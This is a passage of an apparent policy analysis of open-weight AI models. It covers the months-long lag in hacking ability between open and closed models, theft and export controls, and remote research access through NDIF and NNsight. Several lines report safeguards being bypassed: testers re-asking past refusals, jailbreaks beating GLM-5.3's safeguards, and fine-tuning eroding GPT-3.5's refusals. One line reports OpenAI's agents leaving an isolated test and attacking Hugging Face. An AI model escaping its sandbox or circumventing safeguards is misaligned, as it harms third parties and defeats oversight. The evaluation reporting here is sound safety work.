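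*DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that DeepSeek can delay publication, choose a different version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is too high. The default for the most capable models is therefore to keep the weights private unless the evaluators find a safety margin. LAION never specified a default for its public laboratory, so DeepSeek, a private company, has a clearer rule on this point than the best-known public proposal.

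However, most of the people who apply the rule work for DeepSeek. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and it invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. DeepSeek has separated the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases, which should help. It will also explain in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published the model. But it has not promised to publish the full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders may learn that DeepSeek found a margin but be unable to check it.

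刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. There is some evidence that they will accept expensive delays. OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. Sceptics should give these decisions some weight, but the companies made them voluntarily and could reverse them.

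### What the state adds

The simplest reason to involve the state is that voluntary standards differ from company to company. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and kept the weights private. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. One company's caution therefore does little if another can publish a similar model with few checks. The comparison does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks do not measure skill with weapons.

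Companies also differ in how much they disclose. Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not require it to publish one. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety testing. Özcan and colleagues welcomed the delay as a possible precedent, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the tests or insist on them.

State institutes can supply some of the missing checks. Britain's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests advanced models for severe risks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. Such institutes can use the same method to compare models from rival companies. They can also work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, which have secret information about threats that a company would not normally see.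 Özcan and colleagues suggest that the institutes turn this information into guidance that other countries and developers can use without learning the secrets.

An institute that tests a model only with the developer's consent depends on the company it is checking. The company can limit the testers' time, tools or access to versions of the model, and it can publish the model regardless of what they find.

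The European Union has gone further by giving developers legal duties under the AI Act. Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how makers of general-purpose models can comply. The Code recommends safety measures before release for both open and closed models. Because developers can hardly monitor a model that people run on their own machines, it puts more emphasis on safeguards, documentation and warnings before the weights are released.

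In the United States, the order against Anthropic showed that the government could already force a company to withdraw a hosted model. The order was crude because it was based on users' nationality rather than their intended use. Bills now before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, could replace such improvised orders with settled rules. Any such law will do little about unrestricted release unless it covers open-weight developers and takes effect before they publish their models.

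Seger and colleagues list the main legal tools governments could use, which are licensing developers, fining those that break safety rules, and making them liable for the harm their models cause. Liability works poorly for open weights if it applies only after an attack, because a victim may not be able to identify the model, and a small developer may be unable to pay for a large disaster. A licence or a mandatory audit can stop a release before it happens, but officials need enough skill to judge the evidence and enough staff to do it quickly.

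National law also applies only within a country's borders, so opponents of strict rules argue that supervision would hold back only domestic developers. DeepSeek's new policy slightly weakens this argument because it shows that at least one major Chinese developer is prepared to withhold weights. DeepSeek's decision does not commit other Chinese companies to do the same.

### Who gives permission

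The best argument for leaving models with companies is that the companies already have the models, staff and computers. The European "CERN for AI" would need more than €30 billion and several years to assemble them. A government that supervises companies needs testers, lawyers and some computing power, which cost far less. It can also supervise the models people use now, whereas a public laboratory controls only its own.

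The drawback is that outsiders depend on the company's permission. A developer can favour researchers likely to help its business, choose an auditor known to be lenient, or end an arrangement after an embarrassing result. Seger and colleagues describe a subtler problem, which they call "independence by permissions". Academics may do honest and rigorous work, but the company influences what they study by deciding which parts of the model they can access. They may not know what to ask for, since only the company knows what it has built, and it has little reason to share any suspicions about the model.

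Mandatory access would partly answer this objection. Seger and colleagues want governments to consider requiring audits of dangerous models and having the reports published, or at least shared with an official overseer. A separate body with members from several sectors would decide which researchers get access and how much. The group suggested Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, for this role. A company could then not cut off a critic just because it disliked the findings.

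An inspector can demand a document or a login, but it is harder to make a company reveal what its engineers know and have not written down, such as where strange results turned up in training and which experiments they abandoned. The staff of a public laboratory would know these things about their own models. That is an advantage, though it would not tell them much about a company's quite different system.

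Shevlane's shared hub offers a compromise. If a government paid for the hub and companies placed their weights there, public officials could give researchers access without asking the company each time. The hub would then in effect be a public laboratory that hosts models but does not train them. This would avoid most of the cost of building a frontier model, but it would give spies another place to steal one from, and companies would probably resist handing over their most valuable property.

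Shevlane also argues that downloading a model gives a person the freedom to use it but no say in how anyone else does. This is his reply to people who think only open release can keep power out of the companies' hands. He compares it with making handcuffs widely available, which would not give everyone the power to make arrests. Similarly, workers whose employer monitors them with AI can hardly use the same system to monitor the employer. For the public to have a say over how AI is used, some institution has to be able to set and enforce rules.

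That reply works only if the institution is accountable to the public. Shevlane suggests that developers could refuse to serve governments that would use AI for political repression. A company can refuse a foreign government fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to refuse the government that licenses its models, inspects its servers and can order it to shut them down.

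## How long can restricted access keep a capability out of general reach?

Restricted access keeps an ability out of general reach only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. How long that takes depends on the lag between a frontier model and the first open-weight model that matches it. Estimates of this lag made in 2026 range from about two to about eight months, depending on the ability and the method.

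### Measuring the lag in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which were both candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking when they were released.

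Part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as breaking into a website, attacking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI judged that 18 need a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

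AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The one it describes in most detail, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

AISI measured the lag by finding an earlier closed model that had performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. Those two models were released 4.3 months apart, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight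 models from January to September 2025.

AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than of short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the next step was too hard or the model lost track of a long plan.

V4-Pro was further behind. It trailed by five months on the short tasks, and on The Last Ones it did worse than a second-rank Anthropic model released seven months earlier. So the headline figure describes the best open-weight model, not a typical one. That is the right choice for studying misuse, because an attacker can choose the best model.

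The open-weight models were also cheaper to run:

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length range run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| Full-length range run | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

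AISI worked these out from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so real costs may differ.

Safeguards barely hindered the tests. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. But its test ranges have no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which makes them easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI also warned against applying its figures to other abilities, such as biology. It did not know whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

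### After the April jump

The next open-weight model seemed far from repeating it. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July. It published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

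*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model is given a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, scoring points for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The top American models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

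On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

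A one-in-ten success rate is more dangerous than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. In a real network, though, early failures might alert the defenders.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The institutes rated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that rating is less certain than those of other models. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

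This assessment does not contradict a lag of four to seven months, because a short lag can go with a large gap in ability when the frontier is moving fast. If the frontier's ability doubles every T months, a model L months behind is weaker by a factor of

2^(L ÷ T)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. It finds that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If task length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

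By the autumn, open-weight models had largely caught up with the spring's jump. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, dated 8 December, AISI (2026) tested Moonshot's successor model on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, though neither completed the hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

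### Why the estimates differ

CAISI instead estimates one ability score for each model from its results on many tests, allowing for the difficulty of each task, and then finds when the American frontier had that score. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would take a model from solving a task half the time to solving it ten times out of eleven.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a hacking score close to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with the results of AISI's short tasks. The model's overall ability is closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it lags by about six months. In May, CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind overall.

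How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Mythos Preview 92.9, so that test barely separates them. On a private test, in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have leaked into the model's training data. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set of benchmarks gives a misleading history of the lag.

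The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a stronger open-weight model, so it is lowest on release day. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

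Other estimates fall in between. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applied Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
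| CAISI, May | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | The best available | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

The lag between closed and open models shows no clear trend. The lag in hacking shrank after 2025, but *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the general lag had grown slightly from the three months that Epoch AI measured in October 2025. For hacking, six months is a reasonable round figure, give or take perhaps two months.

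All these estimates count from the day a closed model became available. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the time between the first model to reach a score and the first open-weight model to match it may be longer.

### What a laboratory's decision to publish changes

Given an estimate of the lag, we can work out how much difference a public laboratory would make by publishing. Suppose a frontier model first gains some ability in month 0. The laboratory's models trail the frontier by g months, so they gain the ability in month g. The laboratory holds its model back for d months and publishes it in month g + d. Developers elsewhere publish an equally capable open-weight model in month L.

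The public gets the ability from whoever publishes first, in month L or month g + d, whichever is earlier. Without the laboratory, the public would have waited until month L. Publication therefore brings the ability forward by

max(0, L − g − d) months

where "max" means that the result is zero if the subtraction gives a negative number.

If public models trail the frontier by six months (L = 6), a frontier laboratory that publishes at once gives everyone the capability six months early. If it waits three months, they get it three months early, and if it waits six, publishing gives them no earlier access. A laboratory a year behind the frontier cannot speed up public access, whenever it publishes, because an equal model has already been public for six months by the time the laboratory finishes its own.

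| How far the laboratory trails the frontier | Publishes at once | Waits 3 months | Waits 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months early | 3 months early | No change |
| 2 months | 4 months early | 1 month early | No change |
| 4 months | 2 months early | No change | No change |
| 12 months | No change | No change | No change |

Whether a public laboratory publishes its models or restricts access to them therefore affects misuse only if the laboratory is ahead of the best open-weight models. Even then, withholding a model for longer than L − g months does not reduce misuse any further. After that, attackers can use someone else's model, while the laboratory's users still have no copy.

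The laboratory has to choose d before it knows L. If it is three months behind the frontier and publishes at once, it makes the ability public one month earlier if L is four months and four months earlier if L is seven, and both values are consistent with AISI's estimate. It could instead wait until somebody else publishes an equal model. DeepSeek's policy similarly depends on what others have released, applying lighter checks to models below the strongest downloadable one. If every developer waited, nobody would go first and the ability would stay private, which the laboratory's overseers may want if the ability is dangerous.

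The formula assumes that the two models have the same ability. A laboratory could trail by a year overall and still lead in one ability, especially if it worked on approaches that companies neglect, as the European "CERN for AI" would. It would therefore need to estimate g and L separately for hacking, biology and any other dangerous ability. If it published its training data and code along with its weights, it would also release more than a company that later published only weights.

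A more doubtful assumption is that the laboratory's work does not affect L. Developers elsewhere could build on a published frontier model and catch up sooner with the next one. They can also distil a model they cannot download by training on its answers, so a laboratory that sells access could shorten L without giving anyone a copy.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking. That is plausible, since closed services block many hacking requests, and a model trained on their answers would have few good examples to learn from. But the think tank CEPA notes that the signatories of the July letter on open weights reject the charge that Kimi K3 was built on stolen material. Kimi K3.1 Pro also overcame much of the weakness within months, so if closed models' refusals do slow imitators, the delay seems to be short.

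L could also grow. On 24 July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. If L is six months, a laboratory that publishes models a year behind the frontier does not affect when each ability becomes generally available. If L rose to 18 months, the same laboratory would make each ability available six months earlier. A policy of publishing freely because others already do would then need to change.

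The formula gives only a number of months. Multiplying that number by the extra harm attackers could do in each of those months gives a rough estimate of marginal risk.

### What defenders can do with the time

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. Anthropic tried to give defenders this time through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders in the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the programme began, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had ended the defenders' head start. Anthropic's testers used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

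Finding 10,000 flaws does not make 10,000 systems safe, because somebody has to write each fix and every user has to install it. Suppose half of the machines that are still vulnerable get the fix every two months. After four months a quarter are still exposed, and after seven months about 9 percent, so three extra months protect many people. Now suppose it takes a year to reach half of them, as it might with hospital equipment that staff can't easily take out of service. Then 79 percent are exposed after four months and 67 percent after seven. (The rates are invented.)

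The head start that restricted access gives defenders may not help all of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a critic of open release who observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A six-month head start is also worth little to defenders who have no access to the restricted model, or against a threat such as a new virus, for which a defence may take years.

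Encryption is a harder test of restricted access than software flaws are. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

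If an open-weight model could find the same weaknesses six months after the statement, it would do so in June 2027, just as two of the world's richest technology companies expect to finish migrating. A small bank or a water company could easily take longer. The interval may be longer than six months, because the lag is measured from a model's release and these models are unreleased. But migration can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, if the weaknesses turn out to make them readable.

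This case supports restriction more strongly than Glasswing does, because almost everyone uses the same few encryption methods and replacing them takes years. It also supports testing early for dangerous abilities. The companies endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Each new generation of closed models has a head start over open ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates the lead at about six months, expects it to continue, and describes it as a chance for trustworthy closed models to warn people and prepare. That is reasonable if defenders can finish the work for one generation before the next arrives. If they fall another month behind with each generation, the number of unrepaired systems will grow even if the gap between closed and open models stays the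 same.

### Theft and leaks

The planned holding period can also end early. Someone who steals the weights does not have to wait for an open-weight developer to catch up. RAND's five security levels differ in the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who spend modest effort on many targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
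| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations |

The level a laboratory needs depends on whom it wants to keep the model from. A criminal or an angry employee might sell the weights or post them online, which would put the capability in general reach. A foreign intelligence service would more likely keep its copy secret. Level 3 therefore does most to preserve the public's head start, while levels 4 and 5 preserve the lead over rival states. The two aims overlap if a state passes stolen weights to its own companies and those companies publish a model based on the weights, which would shorten L.

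A large model is somewhat harder to steal because its files take longer to copy. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 TB. If a laboratory let no more than 1 GB an hour leave its network, copying them would take 65 days, during which staff could notice. A gigabyte of text is roughly 250 million tokens, so the limit would leave plenty of room for answering users. It would not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the higher levels also depend on guards, vetting and a small number of copies.

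Approved users are the next weak point. Meta lost control of LLaMA after it sent copies to approved researchers. Users under controlled access have no copy to leak, but they can leak what they made with the model. A working attack program, or a description of a flaw in an encryption method, is useful to people who have never used the model. This is presumably why Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their findings and also tightened security around the models. A public laboratory would need rules on which results its visitors could publish, and those rules would sometimes keep useful science from people who need it.

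A model can also do harm outside the laboratory while its weights stay inside. In July, OpenAI's agents left a supposedly isolated test and attacked Hugging Face. Because OpenAI held the weights, it could at least stop the agents and change how it tested them. Anyone who proposes a sandbox for the most dangerous models, as LAION did, has to plan for models acting outside it as well as for theft of the weights.

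### Export controls and bans

Even if a laboratory's security were perfect, others could still develop the same capability independently. Governments can try to slow them by controlling what crosses their borders, and the June order against Anthropic was an early attempt. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the order as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. Within days of the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it, and advertised that it was available across borders.

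The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, sees this as evidence that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. But GLM-5.2 was not really comparable. In CAISI's tests from that time, it scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. Customers who only wanted help with ordinary programming could switch to it, but it was no substitute for an attacker who wanted the strongest hacking model. The order therefore had an immediate economic cost, but it may also have briefly improved security.

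Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can give orders to the developer before the weights are published, but afterwards it can act only on what people need to use them, such as chips and hosting.

Chips are the most familiar of these. Just Security accepts that controls on advanced chip-making equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI when innovation is spread around the world. On that view, controls lengthen L by some months but not indefinitely. That could still be worthwhile, because a restricted laboratory's decision to keep its weights makes a difference during each added month.

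A poorly designed rule can also give developers a reason to publish their weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of some closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. A developer could have avoided the controls by publishing its weights, which would have made later control impossible. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

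A ban on dangerous open-weight models would go further. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what such a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

MacCarthy thinks a ban could work. He says the objection that only criminals would then have the models repeats an argument against gun control, and that governments have banned guns with good results. A criminal would usually have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, and an American ban can cover all of these companies. Some copies would still circulate underground, but they would be harder to find and use.

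He is probably right about the largest models. Few criminals own sixteen data-centre chips, so most would have to rent them, and the chips' owner could refuse if they knew what to look for. The argument is much weaker for models that run on a laptop, which people can share and run without a cloud company. It also weakens as smaller models reach the abilities of today's large ones. An American ban would not bind a Chinese hosting company, so it might hardly affect a foreign attacker, while American businesses and security teams would lose the models at once. Such a ban would reduce casual misuse at home more than attacks by organised groups abroad.

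American law may make it harder for the government to restrict access, because the First Amendment limits its power to stop people from publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they do. Without them, a developer who was refused a license might challenge the decision in court, and a judge could overturn the whole system. A public laboratory would largely avoid this problem with its own models, because a government that declines to publish its own work is not stopping anyone else from publishing.

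## Can researchers do their work without a copy of the weights?

A laboratory that keeps its weights private withholds them from scientists as well as criminals. How much this limits research depends on what researchers do with weights and how much of that a host could let them do remotely.

### What researchers have done with weights

The most detailed count comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, chose eight families of downloadable models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Alibaba's Qwen. For each family they took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, which gave them 557 papers. They set aside those that merely mentioned a model, and those that only prompted one, meaning that the researchers typed in text and studied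 the replies. Anyone can prompt a closed model too. In the remaining 258 papers, the researchers had done something that required the weights. (Without duplicates, the figures are 516 and 242.)

Miller and colleagues sorted this work into seven uses. Many papers fall under several, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The study did not examine how much of the work a willing host could support on its own machines, but the last column gives a rough answer.

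| Use | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers | Possible on a host's machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapting the model to a task or subject | 67% | Yes, if researchers can choose the training method |
| Examination | Reading the model's weights or internal values | 27% | Yes |
| Compression | Making the model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% | Partly, since the smaller model is itself a copy and would have to stay |
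| Modification | Other changes, such as letting the model handle longer texts | 16% | Mostly |
| Continued pretraining | Broadening the model's knowledge with a large body of new text | 8% | Yes, at high cost |
| Combination | Joining the model to another one | 8% | Only if the other model runs there too |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how the model runs on particular chips or devices | 1% | Only on the host's own hardware |

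For comparison, they read nearly 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3. Researchers had used the models in 129 of these, always by prompting and never by fine-tuning. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's programming interface. Some of that work mattered for safety. Without access to the weights, one group found that fine-tuning on a handful of hostile examples weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

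We can't tell from the study what share of all AI research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues started from downloadable models and kept only the papers that needed the weights. They also left out models released after April 2024. They defined need narrowly, by comparing each fine-tuning project with what OpenAI's service allowed. In June 2025, customers could upload at most 512 MB of training data and adjust a few settings. The service reported the model's errors during training but did not show its internal workings.

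If a host offered more access, fewer papers would count as needing weights. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that companies limit access to protect their trade secrets and revenue. A public laboratory would have less reason to worry about revenue but would still have to worry about theft. The study is therefore strong evidence that researchers need much more than a chat window, but only moderate evidence that they need a copy of the weights.

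### Which conclusions need which access

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) starts from the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. It defines a closed model as a system that takes in and returns text but hides everything in between. Such a system creates three problems for science.

They call the first one the versioning problem. A company can change its model without warning, so a result from March may not hold in June. On one test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test.

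The credit assignment problem arises because a commercial chatbot may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, a web search or a calculator. If the chatbot does well at arithmetic, an outsider cannot tell whether the model or the calculator produced the correct answers.

The information restriction problem is that researchers can learn too little from a model's text alone. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has some grasp of the physical world, and gives it a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A model with that grasp should give "leaves", which is odd but possible, a higher probability than "water", which is impossible. Checking this tells the researcher more than seeing the model's most likely next word, but it requires the probabilities of words the model would probably never have written.

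How much these problems matter depends on the claim:

- To show that some system can do a task at all, or to produce an answer that people then check by other means, such as a mathematical proof, a closed model is enough.
- To say how a model generally behaves, researchers need a fixed version. A closed model could work in principle if its provider solved the versioning problem.
- To compare models, they also need to know that the model itself produced the result, so the provider would have to solve the credit assignment problem too.
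- To explain behaviour from a model's outputs, they need a solution to all three problems.
- To explain behaviour from a model's internal mechanisms, a closed model is not enough.

An open-weight model is enough for every kind of claim except those that trace a behaviour back to its origin. For those, a researcher may also need the training data or code.

Michaelov and colleagues tell researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can. They make an exception for studies of how AI affects people, which should usually examine the products people use. But a host could solve the three problems with closed models without handing over a copy of the weights, by keeping each version available under a permanent name, running the model without the surrounding product, and returning probabilities and internal values as well as text. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed provider that both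 guarantees access to fixed versions and gives researchers a way to trust the guarantee.

### An experiment on someone else's machine

A public service in the United States already offers most of this for models that anyone can download. Northeastern University developed the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) with money from the US National Science Foundation. (Inference means running a trained model.) According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs on the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois and is free for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or collaborator. They use it through a free program called NNsight.

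A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer transforms. The model computes new activations for each text, using the same weights every time. People who study how a model reaches an answer spend much of their time reading activations, or changing them to see what happens.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how this works at a distance:

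1. The researcher writes the experiment in ordinary Python code on a laptop. NNsight loads an outline of the model, which gives the size of every part but contains no weights.
2. When the code reads or changes something inside the model, NNsight records the instruction without carrying it out. The complete set of instructions is called an intervention graph.
3. NNsight sends the instructions and the text to a shared machine that already has the model in memory.
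4. The machine runs the model. When the run reaches a layer named in the instructions, the machine copies or overwrites the activations there and then continues.
5. The machine sends back the values that the researcher marked for saving, and nothing else.

One of the paper's examples uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researcher supplies two unfinished sentences, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". Normally, the model completes the second with "Paris". The researcher then asks the machine to replace the activations at the last token of "Louvre" with those at the last token of "Colosseum", at the sixth of the model's 32 layers. After this change, the model completes the sentence about the Louvre with "Rome".

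The sentence has not changed, so the copied numbers must be the cause. By the sixth layer, that one position evidently held enough information about the landmark to determine the city. The information may also be present elsewhere, which the researcher could test by repeating the swap at other layers and positions with a small change to the code.

The swap involves 4,096 numbers (about 8 KB), which stay on the machine along with the 16 GB of weights. The researcher gets back the model's scores for possible next words. The published code runs on the researcher's own computer by default, but adding one setting sends the same experiment to the Fabric.

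NNsight can also train a model remotely, which matters because fine-tuning is the most common use in the Georgetown study. In another example, the host's machines train a small add-on for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and send it back to the researcher, while the model's weights stay the same. The add-on only teaches the model to answer "Paris" to a blank prompt, so the example shows that the method works but not how well it would work for a serious project.

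### How useful remote access has been

For large models, researchers may benefit more from a place to run experiments than from a copy of the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on the internal workings of open-weight models. Even after stronger models could be downloaded, about 61 percent of the papers since February 2023 studied models that scored under 40 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 percent. The researchers were free to download better models, but many probably lacked the chips or engineering skill to work with them. In the team's tests, remote experiments ran faster than those on a university computing cluster once models reached about 3 billion parameters.

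*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European pilot of such a service, which ran a copy of the system on a server with eight graphics chips at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The team accepted 16 of 29 applicants, from seven countries, for a six-week trial. Users rated the service's ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and all who gave feedback wanted to keep their access. About half thought it had saved them 10 to 30 percent of their time. But downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes, experiments were sometimes interrupted, and models spread over several chips occasionally crashed.

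This is encouraging for a small university project but weak evidence about large models. Few participants returned feedback, and they mostly used GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model, both of which run on a good laptop. They only occasionally used the largest model available, which had 70 billion parameters.

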